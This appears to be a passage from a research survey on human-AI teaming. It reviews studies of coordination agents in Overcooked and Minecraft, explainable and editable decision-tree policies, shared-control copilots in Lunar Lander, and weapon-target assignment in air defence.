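Here s′ is the next state, a is the agent's own action, and p is the probability that the agent's network gave to what actually happened. The penalty makes the agent learn about its partner without labels for the partner's intentions. For example, if the partner is standing at a pot holding an onion, the pot will contain one more onion at the next step only if the partner drops it in, so the network can't predict the pot's contents without predicting the partner's action. When the researchers removed the penalty, scores with separately trained agents fell clearly.

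A simple foraging game shows why agents need a pool of training partners as well as many layouts. Two players score only if they both go to the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play across many layouts coped well with new goal positions but did worse with unfamiliar partners. When both the goal positions and the partners were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with Cross-Environment Co-Play. The self-play agents evidently still relied on some conventions that new partners didn't share, even when the layout changed.

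The researchers then tested six agents with 73 people. They randomly assigned each person to one of two kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, to play one game with each agent. The Cross-Environment Co-Play agent and the agent trained with Jha and colleagues' method had never trained in either kitchen, while the other four had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. Cross-Environment Co-Play still had the highest average score, by a statistically significant margin. People also rated it the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way.

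However, each game lasted only 200 steps, or 30 to 40 seconds at the speeds of Zhao's and Strouse's games, and cooking one soup takes 20 of those steps. The result is good evidence about first impressions, but it can't show whether people would still like the agent after an hour or learn to rely on it too much.

The study also casts doubt on whether variety within the pool is enough to explain how well an agent plays with people. By the researchers' measure, their own pool was about as varied as that of fictitious co-play and clearly less varied than that of *Diverse Conventions*, yet the *Diverse Conventions* agent scored lower with people. The range of kitchens and the prediction task probably account for much of the difference.

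### Adapting during the game

An agent can do well with a pool of partners without adapting to any of them, by finding one style that works acceptably with all of them. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a guessing game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob gains a point for naming the number, loses a point for a wrong guess, and scores nothing if he passes. He then learns the number.

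Each Alice has her own code. A Bob who guesses blindly is right a quarter of the time and loses half a point per round on average, so if he can't adapt, he does best by passing every round and scoring a total of zero. A Bob who passes until he has seen what each letter means can earn about 12 points, but he has to remember what he has seen and respond differently to every Alice, which is much harder to learn than always passing. As the researchers enlarged the pool of Alices, the single agent trained with all of them fell behind.

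Their remedy is to sort the partners into groups by how well they play together and train a specialist for each group. During a game, another network infers what the partner intends, and the agent switches to the specialist for the most similar group. In Overcooked, this method outperformed a single agent trained with the whole pool, by a margin that grew with the size of the pool.

Cross-Environment Co-Play seems to adapt to its partner to some extent with only one network. A simple classifier could identify from the agent's internal activity whether its partner was an early, middle or late version, and the classifier became more accurate as the game went on. The agent also played differently depending on its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the upper pot held two onions and the right-hand pot held one. With a skilled partner, the agent tended to put its onion in the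 nearer, right-hand pot, apparently because the partner would probably add another. With a weak partner, it tended to fill the upper pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

The evidence is weaker for people. The classifier's estimates of their skill loosely matched their self-reported experience. The researchers acknowledge that the network represents a partner's broad skill level rather than what the partner is about to do.

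Adaptation also has to work over more than one game. In the Overcooked experiments in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved from game to game as they worked out a shared strategy. When people were teamed with a reinforcement-learning agent, they gradually took over the deliveries and left the onions to the agent, but the team's score stayed flat. *NestRL* (2026) uses a better test of adaptation across games, in which an agent plays five games in a row with the same simulated partner and can use what happened in the earlier ones.

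### What a generated pool leaves out

All the partners in these pools learned by trying to score points, so they may lack habits that people have for other reasons. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. A pool trained by fictitious co-play makes only onion soup. If a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, an agent trained with this pool spoils it. Including early versions of the partners in the pool doesn't help, because they are just worse at making onion soup.

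Strouse and colleagues had warned that their method could produce poor partners if the reward doesn't match how people approach a task. In missile defence and surgery the mismatch could be large, because crews follow set procedures and surgeons have habits from their training. A pool of simulated partners trained only for the score would include these procedures and habits only by chance. A half-trained network is also not a good model of a tired or overloaded expert, whose mistakes will be of a different kind.

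A small amount of human data might supply what simulated partners lack. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model on a simulated pool of partners, then on a limited number of human games, so that it can generate new partners. This method again needs recordings of people playing, but perhaps far fewer than a clone of a human player requires.

Success in a new kitchen is also limited evidence of generality, because the generator reuses the walls of the five standard kitchens, including the two in which people played, and the recipe, controls and scoring never change. In surgery, this would be like performing the same operation on a patient with different anatomy. Both cooks can also see everything, so an agent that misjudges its partner can correct itself by watching. In Hanabi, and in much real teamwork, it would have to interpret signals about things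 it can't see.

### Language models as partners

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people cook, play and cooperate, so they might supply the human habits that a generated pool of partners lacks. Their main handicap in Overcooked is speed. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a harder version of the game in which players make burgers, orders expire and each step lasts a quarter of a second. When language models chose the moves directly, they all did worse than a simple hand-written program. Small models answered quickly but achieved little, and larger ones often answered too late.

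The researchers therefore let such a program make the moves. In the background, a language model reads the record of the game, infers and records what the person is trying to do, and revises the program's rules. The effect was greatest for models that reason for a long time. In games with rule-based partners, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting averaged −43 points under a standard framework and 55 under the new one. Scores can be negative because points are deducted for missed orders.

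They then tested four versions with students, all running the small model GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 68 valid sets of results. Each student played two games of about two minutes with each version. In the first kitchen, the full system averaged 112 points, compared with 99 and 98 for two standard frameworks. In the second, it averaged 161, compared with 115 and 120. Removing the part that infers the person's intentions lowered the averages by only eight or nine points, about the size of the statistical uncertainty, and students preferred the version without it in the second kitchen. All the agents used language models, so the experiment does not show how they compare with fictitious co-play or its successors.

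Models have improved a lot since then. Chirra and colleagues, whose Hanabi players follow written conventions, also had 2026 models write programs to play Overcooked V2, a harder version of the game by Gessler and colleagues in which players can't see everything. The model is instructed to write a program that works with unfamiliar partners, and it revises the program based on how the program plays with a copy of itself. The finished program plays without the model, which removes the delay.

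Programs from separate runs of GPT-6 Astra averaged between 137 and 211 points with one another in the six kitchens. Agents trained by fictitious co-play averaged between 1 and 46, partly because they had barely learned the game. The programs also did well in the two kitchens where partners have to work out a convention while they play. The models had no pool of simulated partners and no recordings of human play to train on.

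These partners were all programs, though, and a model that writes good code cannot necessarily predict what a stranger will assume. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had language models play the game in which Alice can signal a cat or a dog to Bob or give up 5 points to lift the barrier. Gemini 3 Pro treated switching on a light as the natural signal for "cat", while GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural signal for "dog". Pairs of different models often scored less than the 5 points they could have guaranteed by lifting the barrier. Two much smaller models chose that safe option.

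More reasoning did not reliably help. It made Claude Opus 5 lift the barrier more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol lifted it far less often than GPT-5.2. Giving both players the same short statement of principles for coordinating with strangers made them lift the barrier consistently. A ship's crew or a surgical team could agree on such a statement with an agent in advance, but Hayler and colleagues tested it only between models.

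## Explaining and editing an agent's policy: studies in Minecraft and Overcooked

All the methods described so far try to improve how an agent decides. After the 2021 Hanabi experiment, Ross Allen suggested having the agent explain its decisions instead. In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's article, Allen imagined a player asking the agent why it had made a strange move. Allen predicted that a good answer would win the player's trust and "totally change" the results, but called this much easier said than done.

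### Explanations during a game of Minecraft

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested how explanations affect people's opinion of an agent and the team's performance. They used Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build with blocks. A person and an agent had to complete an 89-piece house as quickly as possible. The agent could chop wood, mine stone and make tools and planks, but only the person could build. The two shared materials through a chest.

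The agent had not learned its policy. The researchers wrote it by hand as a set of small decision trees, which stood in for trees that a learning method might produce. One tree guessed what the person was doing, and another used that guess to choose the agent's next job. The person saw one of three displays:

- no explanation
- a short status phrase, such as "Chop Birch Wood"
- the decision tree itself, with the active branch highlighted.

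In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded play and answered questions about it every two minutes. Explanations didn't improve their knowledge of what was happening in the game, which they could already see. Both kinds of explanation improved their understanding of how the agent made decisions, but only the tree significantly improved their predictions of what the agent would do next.

In the second experiment, 30 people built the house three times, once with each display. They believed they were working with three different agents, but the policy was always the same. The researchers also timed each person building the house alone and used those times to divide the group into 17 experts and 13 novices. Novices finished sooner with the status phrase than with either the tree or no explanation. Experts took longer with an explanation than without one. The researchers suspect that the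 experts already understood the agent well enough, so reading about it distracted them.

Even so, participants overall rated the agent with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the agent without explanations. Trust also rose, but only among the 15 people whose display left out the agent's guesses about what they were doing. This supports part of Allen's forecast, since people's opinion of the agent improved while its policy stayed the same. But the experts worked more slowly even though they thought better of the agent, so higher ratings alone do not justify an explanation.

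The experiment was also an easy test of trust. The researchers had tuned the agent in a pilot study to be highly collaborative, so it made few confusing moves that needed explaining. They separated experts from novices only after seeing their building times, and the experts were young people who played Minecraft quickly.

### Live explanations from learned agents

Experiments with learned agents in Overcooked have had mixed results. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes a neural network that predicts an agent's next three moves, which the game shows as arrows and icons. In a test with 87 participants, the predictions raised scores in four of five kitchens, both for people working with a fictitious co-play agent and for those working with a self-play agent. Random predictions brought no improvement, so the benefit came from the information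 rather than the display. In the fifth kitchen, the players' routes hardly crossed, so there was little to gain from predicting the agent's moves.

Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, explained their agent's choices in words instead. The agent has the two-layer design from *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025). The upper layer chooses a subtask that people would recognise, such as picking up an onion, and the lower layer makes the individual moves. Fernandes and Sardinha turned the chosen subtasks into short announcements, at most one every six seconds. Of 38 participants, 14 read the announcements, 10 heard them and 14 received none.

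Teams with announcements averaged 114 points and teams without them averaged 125, but the difference was not statistically significant. Scores rose faster from game to game with announcements, but that difference was not significant either. The announcements most clearly affected how people felt about the agent. People who heard them rated their bond with the agent at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for those who read them and 4.7 for those who received none.

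The researchers blame the way the agent made decisions. It chose its subtask again at every time step, so it could announce one thing and then do another. Listeners could hardly miss the mismatch, whereas some readers did not notice the messages until later games. The computer voice may also have put people off, and the sample of ten listeners was small. If the researchers are right, the agent would have to keep to its announced plans for longer, which would mean changing how it makes decisions, something Allen had hoped to avoid.

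### Learned partners that work separately

In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024), Paleja, Munje and colleagues went further and let people change the agent's policy. They first showed that learned partners in Overcooked often work alongside a person without really cooperating.

In the Coordination Ring kitchen, they played with an agent that Carroll and colleagues had put online. A person would naturally pass onions across the central counter so neither player has to walk around it. When the person did this, the agent froze for about 80% of the remaining game and the team scored nothing. When the person instead carried onions around the ring, as the agent did, the team scored 40.

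The researchers then designed a kitchen called Optional Collaboration, where a soup of onions and tomatoes earns 50 points and a soup with one ingredient earns 30. A pair of hand-written programs that worked separately scored 306 points, while a pair that passed each other ingredients scored 408, even though passing took extra time. An agent trained by fictitious co-play averaged only 295 with its training partners.

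Paleja and colleagues suggest that the training pool is the cause. A third of the partners in fictitious co-play are untrained, so an agent may learn not to rely on anyone. They did not test this explanation. If it is correct, the weak partners that helped agents cope with human mistakes may also have taught them not to rely on competent people.

### Reading and editing a decision tree

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a decision tree, so that people could read the policy. The tree receives 13 yes-or-no facts about the kitchen, such as what each player is holding. It chooses whole jobs, such as "get an onion", and a separate planning program works out the route.

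Decision trees are hard to train by small adjustments, because a slight change to a yes-or-no question usually changes nothing. The training method therefore treats each question as a smooth function,

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b))),

where x is the list of facts, w holds their weights, b is a threshold and α sets how sharply y moves from 0 to 1. When the agent acts, each question uses only one fact and has a definite answer. When the agent learns, the program adjusts the weights by using the smooth version.

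Large trees learned better, so the researchers started with 256 leaves, the end points that determine the agent's job. They then removed branches that the agent could never reach. For example, if the tree has already checked that the agent is holding an onion, a second check is unnecessary. This left two leaves in one kitchen and three in the other, so the finished policies contained only one or two checks.

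A made-up example shows how a player might edit such a tree. Suppose the agent stands near the onions, the person stands near the tomatoes, and the tree is as follows:

- Is the agent holding an onion?
  - No: get an onion.
  - Yes: put it in the pot (90% of the time) or on the shared counter (10%).

The person needs onions for the more valuable soup, but receives only one in ten and can't tell when it will come. After the game, the person adds a question:

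- Is the agent holding an onion?
  - No: get an onion.
  - Yes: is there already an onion on the counter?
    - No: put it on the counter.
    - Yes: put it in the pot.

The agent now keeps one onion ready for the person and uses the rest itself. If the person had instead told it to put every onion on the counter, the counter would have filled up and the agent's pot would have stayed empty.

The interface let players add or remove questions, choose which fact a question used, and set the jobs and their probabilities. Players could expand the tree to 16 leaves and had no time limit.

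### What editing achieved

Fifty people, mostly engineering students, took part, ten in each of five conditions. The conditions differed in the agent's policy and in what happened between games:

- Editing: the person changed the tree.
- Retraining: the program updated a clone of the person from recent play, trained the agent with it for five minutes and showed the person the resulting tree.
- Reading: the person saw the tree, which never changed.
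- Hidden tree: the agent used the same unchanging tree, but the person never saw it.
- Fictitious co-play: the agent used an unchanging neural network, which the person couldn't inspect.

Everyone played four games in Optional Collaboration and four in Forced Coordination, where a barrier makes the players pass items to each other. Both players moved at the same time, so that the agent could not raise the score through speed alone.

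In Forced Coordination, people's best scores were significantly higher with the fictitious co-play agent than in any of the tree conditions, although several people who edited their trees beat the top fictitious co-play score in later games. In Optional Collaboration, people who edited their trees did significantly better than those in the other three tree conditions. They did not do significantly worse than people with the fictitious co-play agent, but with only ten people per condition, this doesn't show that the two groups did equally well. When the researchers counted only the final game, the lead of those who edited their trees was significant only over people who had read an unchanging tree.

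People scored no better when they could read the tree but not change it than when they never saw it. This weakens the case for explanation alone, though people may have learned little from a tree with one or two questions that they couldn't work out by watching.

In Optional Collaboration, no condition came close to the 408 points that two cooperating programs scored. Paleja and colleagues call this a critical negative result for learning-based methods. The comparison is rather harsh, because the two programs shared a plan from the start, while each person had to work one out with an unfamiliar partner.

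In Forced Coordination, ratings did not differ between conditions. In Optional Collaboration, people who could edit the agent viewed it more positively than people whose agent had a hidden tree or was retrained by the program. People who worked with the fictitious co-play agent viewed it about as positively as people viewed the agent they could edit. Each person experienced only one condition, so nobody could say which they preferred.

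Editing also suited some people much better than others. The interface's average usability score was 58, but some participants rated it above 75 and others below 35. In Optional Collaboration, people who already knew decision trees improved more from game to game. An experienced surgeon or radar operator may know the work far better than these students did and still struggle with such an interface.

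### Before, during and after an emergency

Explaining a move afterwards doesn't distract the person during the task, but it comes too late to help with the current emergency. It also requires time for a debriefing, though military crews and medical trainees already hold them. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this, also built at Lincoln Laboratory. It replays a Minecraft game from both players' viewpoints while a language model answers questions from a log of events. If the agent kept chopping wood after the person had enough, the person could ask which branch of its decision tree it had been following. Gu and colleagues planned an experiment with the tool but reported no results, so their work does not yet show whether Allen was right. A neural network's log would also contain no such branch,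 and the language model could give a plausible but wrong answer that wins trust the agent doesn't deserve.

A person given a description of the policy beforehand needs time to study it and has to remember it under pressure. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) proposes showing operators selected examples of an agent's behaviour before they supervise it, because they may not have time while supervising to read an explanation and decide whether to take over. If the agent keeps learning, the description goes out of date, and the National Academies committee expects people to find it increasingly hard to maintain an accurate understanding of the agent.

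Letting the person change the policy takes the most time and skill. Scores in Forced Coordination tended to fall after people's first edits and recover only later. In missile defence or surgery, an edit would need testing in simulation first, so nobody could safely make one during an emergency.

During the emergency, the person can therefore rely only on edits made and descriptions learned beforehand, and perhaps on a very brief live signal. The arrows in Overcooked suggest that such a signal can help, but the Minecraft experts worked more slowly, which is a reason to let people switch it off. Timing also matters. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, found that hurried people decided faster when they saw an AI system's advice before making their own decision than when they saw it afterwards. However, that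 experiment tested advice, not an agent acting alongside the person.

### Readable or strong

With their training partners, Paleja and colleagues' trees averaged 315 points in Forced Coordination and 171 in Optional Collaboration, while the neural networks averaged 403 and 295. The trees' readability is probably not the only reason for the gap, because the networks trained with a varied pool of partners and the trees trained with only one.

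Good small decision trees are hard to find. *SPOT* (2025), which proposes a method for training them, notes that a person can follow such a tree by hand. It also notes that a designer can't simply fit the tree to a fixed set of examples, because each change to the tree also changes the situations the agent will meet. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) simplify trees by retesting the policy after each proposed cut. They report that the trees became more readable and still performed well, but on standard control tasks without a human partner.

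A readable tree would also be harder to build outside Overcooked. The tree was small because the game supplied ready-made facts and a planner handled the routes. In surgery, other software would first have to turn camera images into facts such as "the vessel is clamped", and people reading the tree would not see that software's errors.

Better training may stop agents and people from working separately, even without a readable policy. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, reward an agent for actions that make a teammate's useful next step more likely. If putting an onion on the counter raises the predicted chance of such a step from 20% to 60%, the agent gets a bonus proportional to the 40-point rise. Agents trained with the full method outscored rival agents, including in a study where 30 people played in teams of two people and one agent. But people who disagree with such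 an agent can't change its behaviour by editing a tree.

For high-stakes work, a sensible compromise may be to make only the division of labour readable and editable, and leave finer control to stronger software. An officer or surgeon could then check beforehand which jobs the agent will take and when it will hand them over, without following its every movement.

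## Sharing the controls of one craft: the Lunar Lander studies

Hanabi players take turns, and each Overcooked player moves a separate cook. When two partners steer one machine at the same time, every input immediately affects them both. A correction that comes a fifth of a second late may be useless, and two sensible plans can cancel each other out. A surgeon and a robot guiding the same instrument would have these problems, but researchers have often studied them in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a small craft between two flags. A main engine slows the craft's fall, and two side thrusters tilt it and push it sideways.

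A person and an agent can share the controls in two ways. In blended control, both can use all the thrusters, and the agent may adjust the person's input before it takes effect. In partitioned control, each has its own thrusters and neither can land the craft alone.

### Blended control

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent they call a copilot. It receives the craft's position, speed and tilt, but not the location of the flags, which only the person can see. The copilot therefore has to work out where to land from the person's key presses. During training it loses points for speed and tilt, and at the end of each game it receives a large reward for landing at the right place or a large penalty for crashing.

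A copilot that always took the action it rated highest would often ignore the person. Reddy (2018), in a blog article with the same title, explains why this is harmful: people steer by watching what their inputs do, so their steering gets worse if the inputs have no effect. The copilot instead takes the action closest to the person's, provided that it is good enough. If Q(a) is the return the copilot expects after action a, and Q′(a) is the amount by which this exceeds the value of the worst action, then an action is good enough when

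Q′(a) ≥ (1 − α) Q′(a*),

where a* is the best action. The tolerance α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the copilot always takes its own best action, and at 1 the person always gets their way.

Suppose the craft is falling too fast and the person steers left with the main engine off. The best action is worth 80, the worst −20 and the person's 10. With α = 0.6, an action must be worth at least −20 + 0.4 × 100 = 20, so the person's choice falls short. If every other action with the main engine off also falls below 20, but steering left with it on is worth 50, the copilot keeps the left turn and turns on the engine.

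Twelve people played 30 games alone and 30 with a copilot set to α = 0.6. Whenever they pressed nothing, α dropped to 0. Each of the 12 landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the copilot. The teams landed successfully more often than the copilot alone, but they also crashed more often. In simulation, a copilot without a pilot crashed in only 16% of games but landed at the right place in just 3%.

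Four more people had to land a real quadrotor drone on a pad with its camera facing an object known only to them. They succeeded more often with the copilot, though Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal. Here α was 1 when the person pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so the person and the copilot took turns at the controls rather than blending their inputs. People usually turned the camera first and then left the landing to the copilot.

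### When the two sides fight

Some of the Lunar Lander players complained that the copilot was inconsistent and stabilised the craft too aggressively, which slowed its descent. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, measured the harm this kind of interference can do. Eight people landed successfully in 14% of the games they played alone and in 68% of those they played with an existing type of copilot that was always active. In 14% of the games with the copilot, it kept the craft from landing until time ran out.

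McMahan and colleagues' own copilot steps in only when its action is better than the person's for every place the person might want to land. If the person steers left and that makes sense for even one possible site, the copilot doesn't intervene. With this copilot, people landed successfully in 92% of games, and they rated it easier to use and felt more in control. But they crashed in 8% of games, compared with 4% with the always-active copilot. If a crash is much worse than a failed attempt, as it would be in surgery, the always-active copilot could be the better choice.

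*Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) also trains a copilot to interfere as little as possible, by making small corrections to the person's input. In Lunar Lander, every participant preferred the copilot to a placebo.

Other methods mix the two inputs. If h is the person's input and w the agent's, the craft receives

(1 − γ)h + γw,

where γ is the agent's share. Mixing can be worse than either input alone. If the person steers left around an obstacle and the agent steers right, an equal mix goes straight into it. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, therefore trained an agent to keep γ low while the person's goal is unclear. In their test, 12 people moved a cursor past obstacles to a target, and γ rose from an average of 0.28 at the start of a movement to 0.74 once the goal was clear.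 People succeeded in 72% of trials alone, 90% with Reddy and colleagues' method, 93% with McMahan and colleagues' and 98% with the new one. When they set γ themselves, they succeeded in 87%. The new method's lead comes from its inventors' own test, but all three methods clearly beat having no help.

Even a helpful override can feel like a struggle for control if the person doesn't expect it. In a simulated navigation task in *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), one assistant often forced participants onto a shorter path than the one they seemed to want. Participants called it "too aggressive", spent more time wandering and felt unsafe because they couldn't predict what it would do. Most preferred the researchers' own assistant, though it also sometimes overrode their commands.

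### Partitioned control

Partitioned control gives the person and the agent separate controls, so neither can override the other. Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, had a robot arm hold a tray with a ball, two barriers and a hole. The person tilted the tray along one axis and a learning agent tilted it along the other. *Enhancing team performance with transfer-learning during real-world human-robot collaboration* (2022) divided control of a robot arm's movement across a table in the same way.

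Shafti and colleagues' agent learned entirely from play with a person and could solve the maze after about half an hour. Of the first ten people, five did as well with their agent as with a human expert and five did worse. Seven others each trained an agent over 80 attempts and then also played with agents that other people had trained. They tended to do better with agents that behaved like their own. However, one person who did badly with their own agent matched the best result of any participant when playing with someone else's. So practice together doesn't guarantee a good partnership, and a bad result may be due to the agent rather than the person.

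Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, applied this arrangement to Lunar Lander. The agent controls the main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters. They argue that blended control reduces the agent to a safety net, and that when people can take back parts of a task, they often take back so much that the teamwork disappears. A strict division makes both sides cooperate, which is useful in an experiment. But neither the person nor the agent can correct a dangerous mistake by the other, so it would be hard to justify in most high-stakes work.

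### How far the craft drifts during one human delay

Simmons and colleagues estimate that a person takes 140 to 190 milliseconds (ms) to notice a change and act on it. The game runs at 50 frames a second, so each frame lasts 20 ms and a typical delay of 165 ms covers about eight frames.

In their pilot test, people flying alone descended at an average of 0.343 in the game's internal units. By the conversion in Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the game's documentation, this is 0.343 × 7.5 ≈ 2.6 distance units per second. During one delay the craft therefore falls

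2.6 × 0.165 ≈ 0.42 units,

or 13 pixels on the screen, almost half the height of its body. If the partner responds on the next frame, it falls only 0.05 units.

The sideways drift matters more, because the partner's job is to keep the craft level. The main engine pushes along the craft's own axis, so it pushes a tilted craft sideways. The mass and engine power in *lunar_lander.py*, the game's source code, imply an acceleration of about 17.5 units/s². Suppose the craft tilts by 18 degrees, a typical tilt when people fly alone, and the agent keeps the engine on. The sideways acceleration is 17.5 × sin 18° ≈ 5.4 units/s², and before the partner's correction begins the craft gains a sideways speed of

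- 5.4 × 0.02 ≈ 0.1 units per second with an instant partner
- 5.4 × 0.165 ≈ 0.9 units per second with a person.

The landing pad extends only 2 units to either side of its centre, so at the higher speed the craft would cross nearly half that distance in a second.

An agent trained with a partner that reacts instantly learns that firing the engine at a tilt does little harm, because the correction starts at once. With a person, who reacts more slowly, it should fire more briefly or wait until the craft is level, but its training hasn't taught it to do so.

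### Partners with human limits

Fictitious co-play gets its variety from partners at different stages of training. Simmons and colleagues instead vary how quickly and how accurately their partners react. Each of their "cognitively constrained partners" has three delays:

- 80 to 110 ms to process what it observes
- 60 to 80 ms to move, based on a standard estimate of 70 ms
- 120 to 150 ms to recover before it can start another action.

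These are ranges for the averages, which differ between partners. The program draws each delay at random, and a few are much longer than average, as in people. Each key press also lasts at least 80 ms.

The partners also don't notice small changes in speed and tilt. For speed, the threshold is 7% to 11% of the last value the partner noticed, with a fixed minimum. If a partner with a 10% threshold last noticed a speed of 2 units per second, it won't notice a change until the speed has shifted by 0.2 units per second. Slow changes add up, so the partner eventually notices them. The tilt threshold is lower when the craft is nearly upright, because people judge angles best near the vertical.

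The researchers trained each partner to fly the whole craft alone under its own limits, then froze it and let it control only the side thrusters. The teaming agent had already learned to fly when it began training with 45 of these partners, one drawn at random for each game.

Researchers had simulated slow reactions before. In *At Human Speed* (2018), agents playing the fighting game Super Smash Bros. became drastically worse as their reaction delay increased, though these agents were opponents rather than partners. One of Reddy and colleagues' simulated pilots repeated its last action 85% of the time, so each choice lasted about 130 ms on average. A copilot trained without any pilot helped this slow pilot about as much as one trained with it (success rates of 29% and 31%), so practice with slow partners may not matter much. It should be more useful in partitioned control, where the agent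 has to plan around a late input, because a blended copilot can simply override one.

To check whether the constrained partners behave like people, Simmons and colleagues compared them with 20 people new to the game, all flying alone. The constrained partners were closer to people than unconstrained agents were on 15 of 22 measures. People pressed the side thrusters for 299 ms at a time on average, constrained partners for 280 ms and unconstrained agents for 47 ms. On a combined measure, the constrained partners were still about 3.5 times as far from people as two random halves of the human group were from each other, and the unconstrained agents were 6.2 times as far.

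The constrained partners react much faster than people. After the craft tilted noticeably, people took 286 ms to correct it, while constrained partners took 131 ms and unconstrained agents 146 ms. The constrained partners probably react this early because they still receive an unfiltered reading of how fast the craft is rotating, which lets them anticipate the tilt. If 286 ms is typical of beginners, the drift in the example above is too small. The craft would gain about 1.5 units per second of sideways speed, and an agent trained with these partners would still act as if help will come sooner than it does.

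### Cross-play with the other training pools

Simmons and colleagues compared their agents with three other types: one trained by fictitious co-play, one trained with a population of 45 other agents, and one that learned together with a single partner. They trained ten agents of each type and tested them with 15 partners from each of the four training methods. Almost all these partners were new to the agents. A score of 200 points counts as solving the standard version of the game.

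| Agent's training | Score with partners from the same method | Score with partners from the other three | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained partners | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 |
| Population | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 |
| Learning together | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 (not significant) |

Simmons and colleagues emphasise that only their agents scored higher with partners from other methods. This is less impressive than it looks, because their agents had trained with the constrained partners, with whom every type of agent scored worst. Switching to easier partners would naturally raise their agents' scores, and the researchers acknowledge that the changes in score are not directly comparable.

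A fairer test compares two agents using only partners from methods that neither trained with. In this test, the agents trained with constrained partners were significantly ahead of the agents that had learned together, by 27.5 points. They were 4.5 points behind the population-trained agents and 4.0 ahead of fictitious co-play, but neither difference was significant. So practice with slow partners did not make them worse with fast ones. With new constrained partners, they led fictitious co-play by 21 points and had no significant lead over the population-trained agents, though only they had trained with partners of this kind.

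The researchers also changed fictitious co-play slightly by leaving out untrained partners, which crash the craft before the agent can learn anything. They used partners that had completed a third, two thirds or all of their training. In Overcooked, leaving out the early versions of partners had made agents much worse.

The constrained partners did provide variety. For every type of agent, average scores varied from one constrained partner to another with a standard deviation of more than 100 points, compared with 7 to 29 points in the other pools. Some of that spread may just reflect differences in the partners' flying skill, and it doesn't show that the pool covers the ways people differ. For example, people varied much more than the constrained partners in how long they held the main engine on.

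All this evidence is preliminary, because no person had yet played with any of the teaming agents. Simmons and colleagues planned a study in which 100 people would play 20 games with each type of agent, as well as games alone, and then rank the agents. The study would directly test whether cross-play scores predict scores with people. Games last about ten seconds, so each person would spend less than four minutes with each type of agent. The study would therefore measure first encounters rather than the longer adaptation that Shafti and colleagues observed.

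## Air and missile defence

An air-defence crew shares control of a weapon with a computer, and together they may have a minute, or only seconds, to decide whether to fire. A mistake can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had AI advisers for such crews in mind when they tested reinforcement-learning partners in the card game Hanabi. According to the laboratory's article, the experiment was part of the Mission-Ready Reinforcement Learning (MeRLin) project, which studies what has kept collaborative AI from moving out of games into real work.

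### From radar track to launch

The work begins when a radar detects an object and the software starts a track, a running record of where the object is and how it moves. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, divide what follows into four tasks, which repeat until the attack ends:

1. Threat assessment: work out what the object is and how likely it is to strike something the crew protects. Software can infer this from the object's speed, route and distance.
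2. Target selection: choose which threats to deal with first, since there may be more than the defences can handle.
3. Weapon-target assignment: decide which interceptor goes to which threat.
4. Evaluation: check which threats survived.

The US Army uses the Patriot system against aircraft and missiles. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with the system for over 35 years, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Crews need the automatic mode against ballistic missiles because those engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step. But Hawley found that this mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement, so it was barely directable in Johnson and Vera's terms.

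The crew also needs permission to fire. Patriot units belong to the Army but operate under Air Force control, and in 2017 the Air Force held the authority for every Patriot shot. A reinforcement-learning adviser would therefore join a team with several levels of command, and the person reading its advice might not have the authority to act on it.

### Assigning interceptors to threats

The third task has a standard mathematical form. Let Vⱼ be the value at stake if threat j gets through, and pᵢⱼ the chance that interceptor i destroys it. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the crew sends interceptor i at threat j and 0 if not. The aim is to choose the x's that minimise the expected loss,

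Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ.

The product is the chance that every interceptor sent at threat j misses. Multiplying that chance by the threat's value and adding the results for all threats gives the expected loss.

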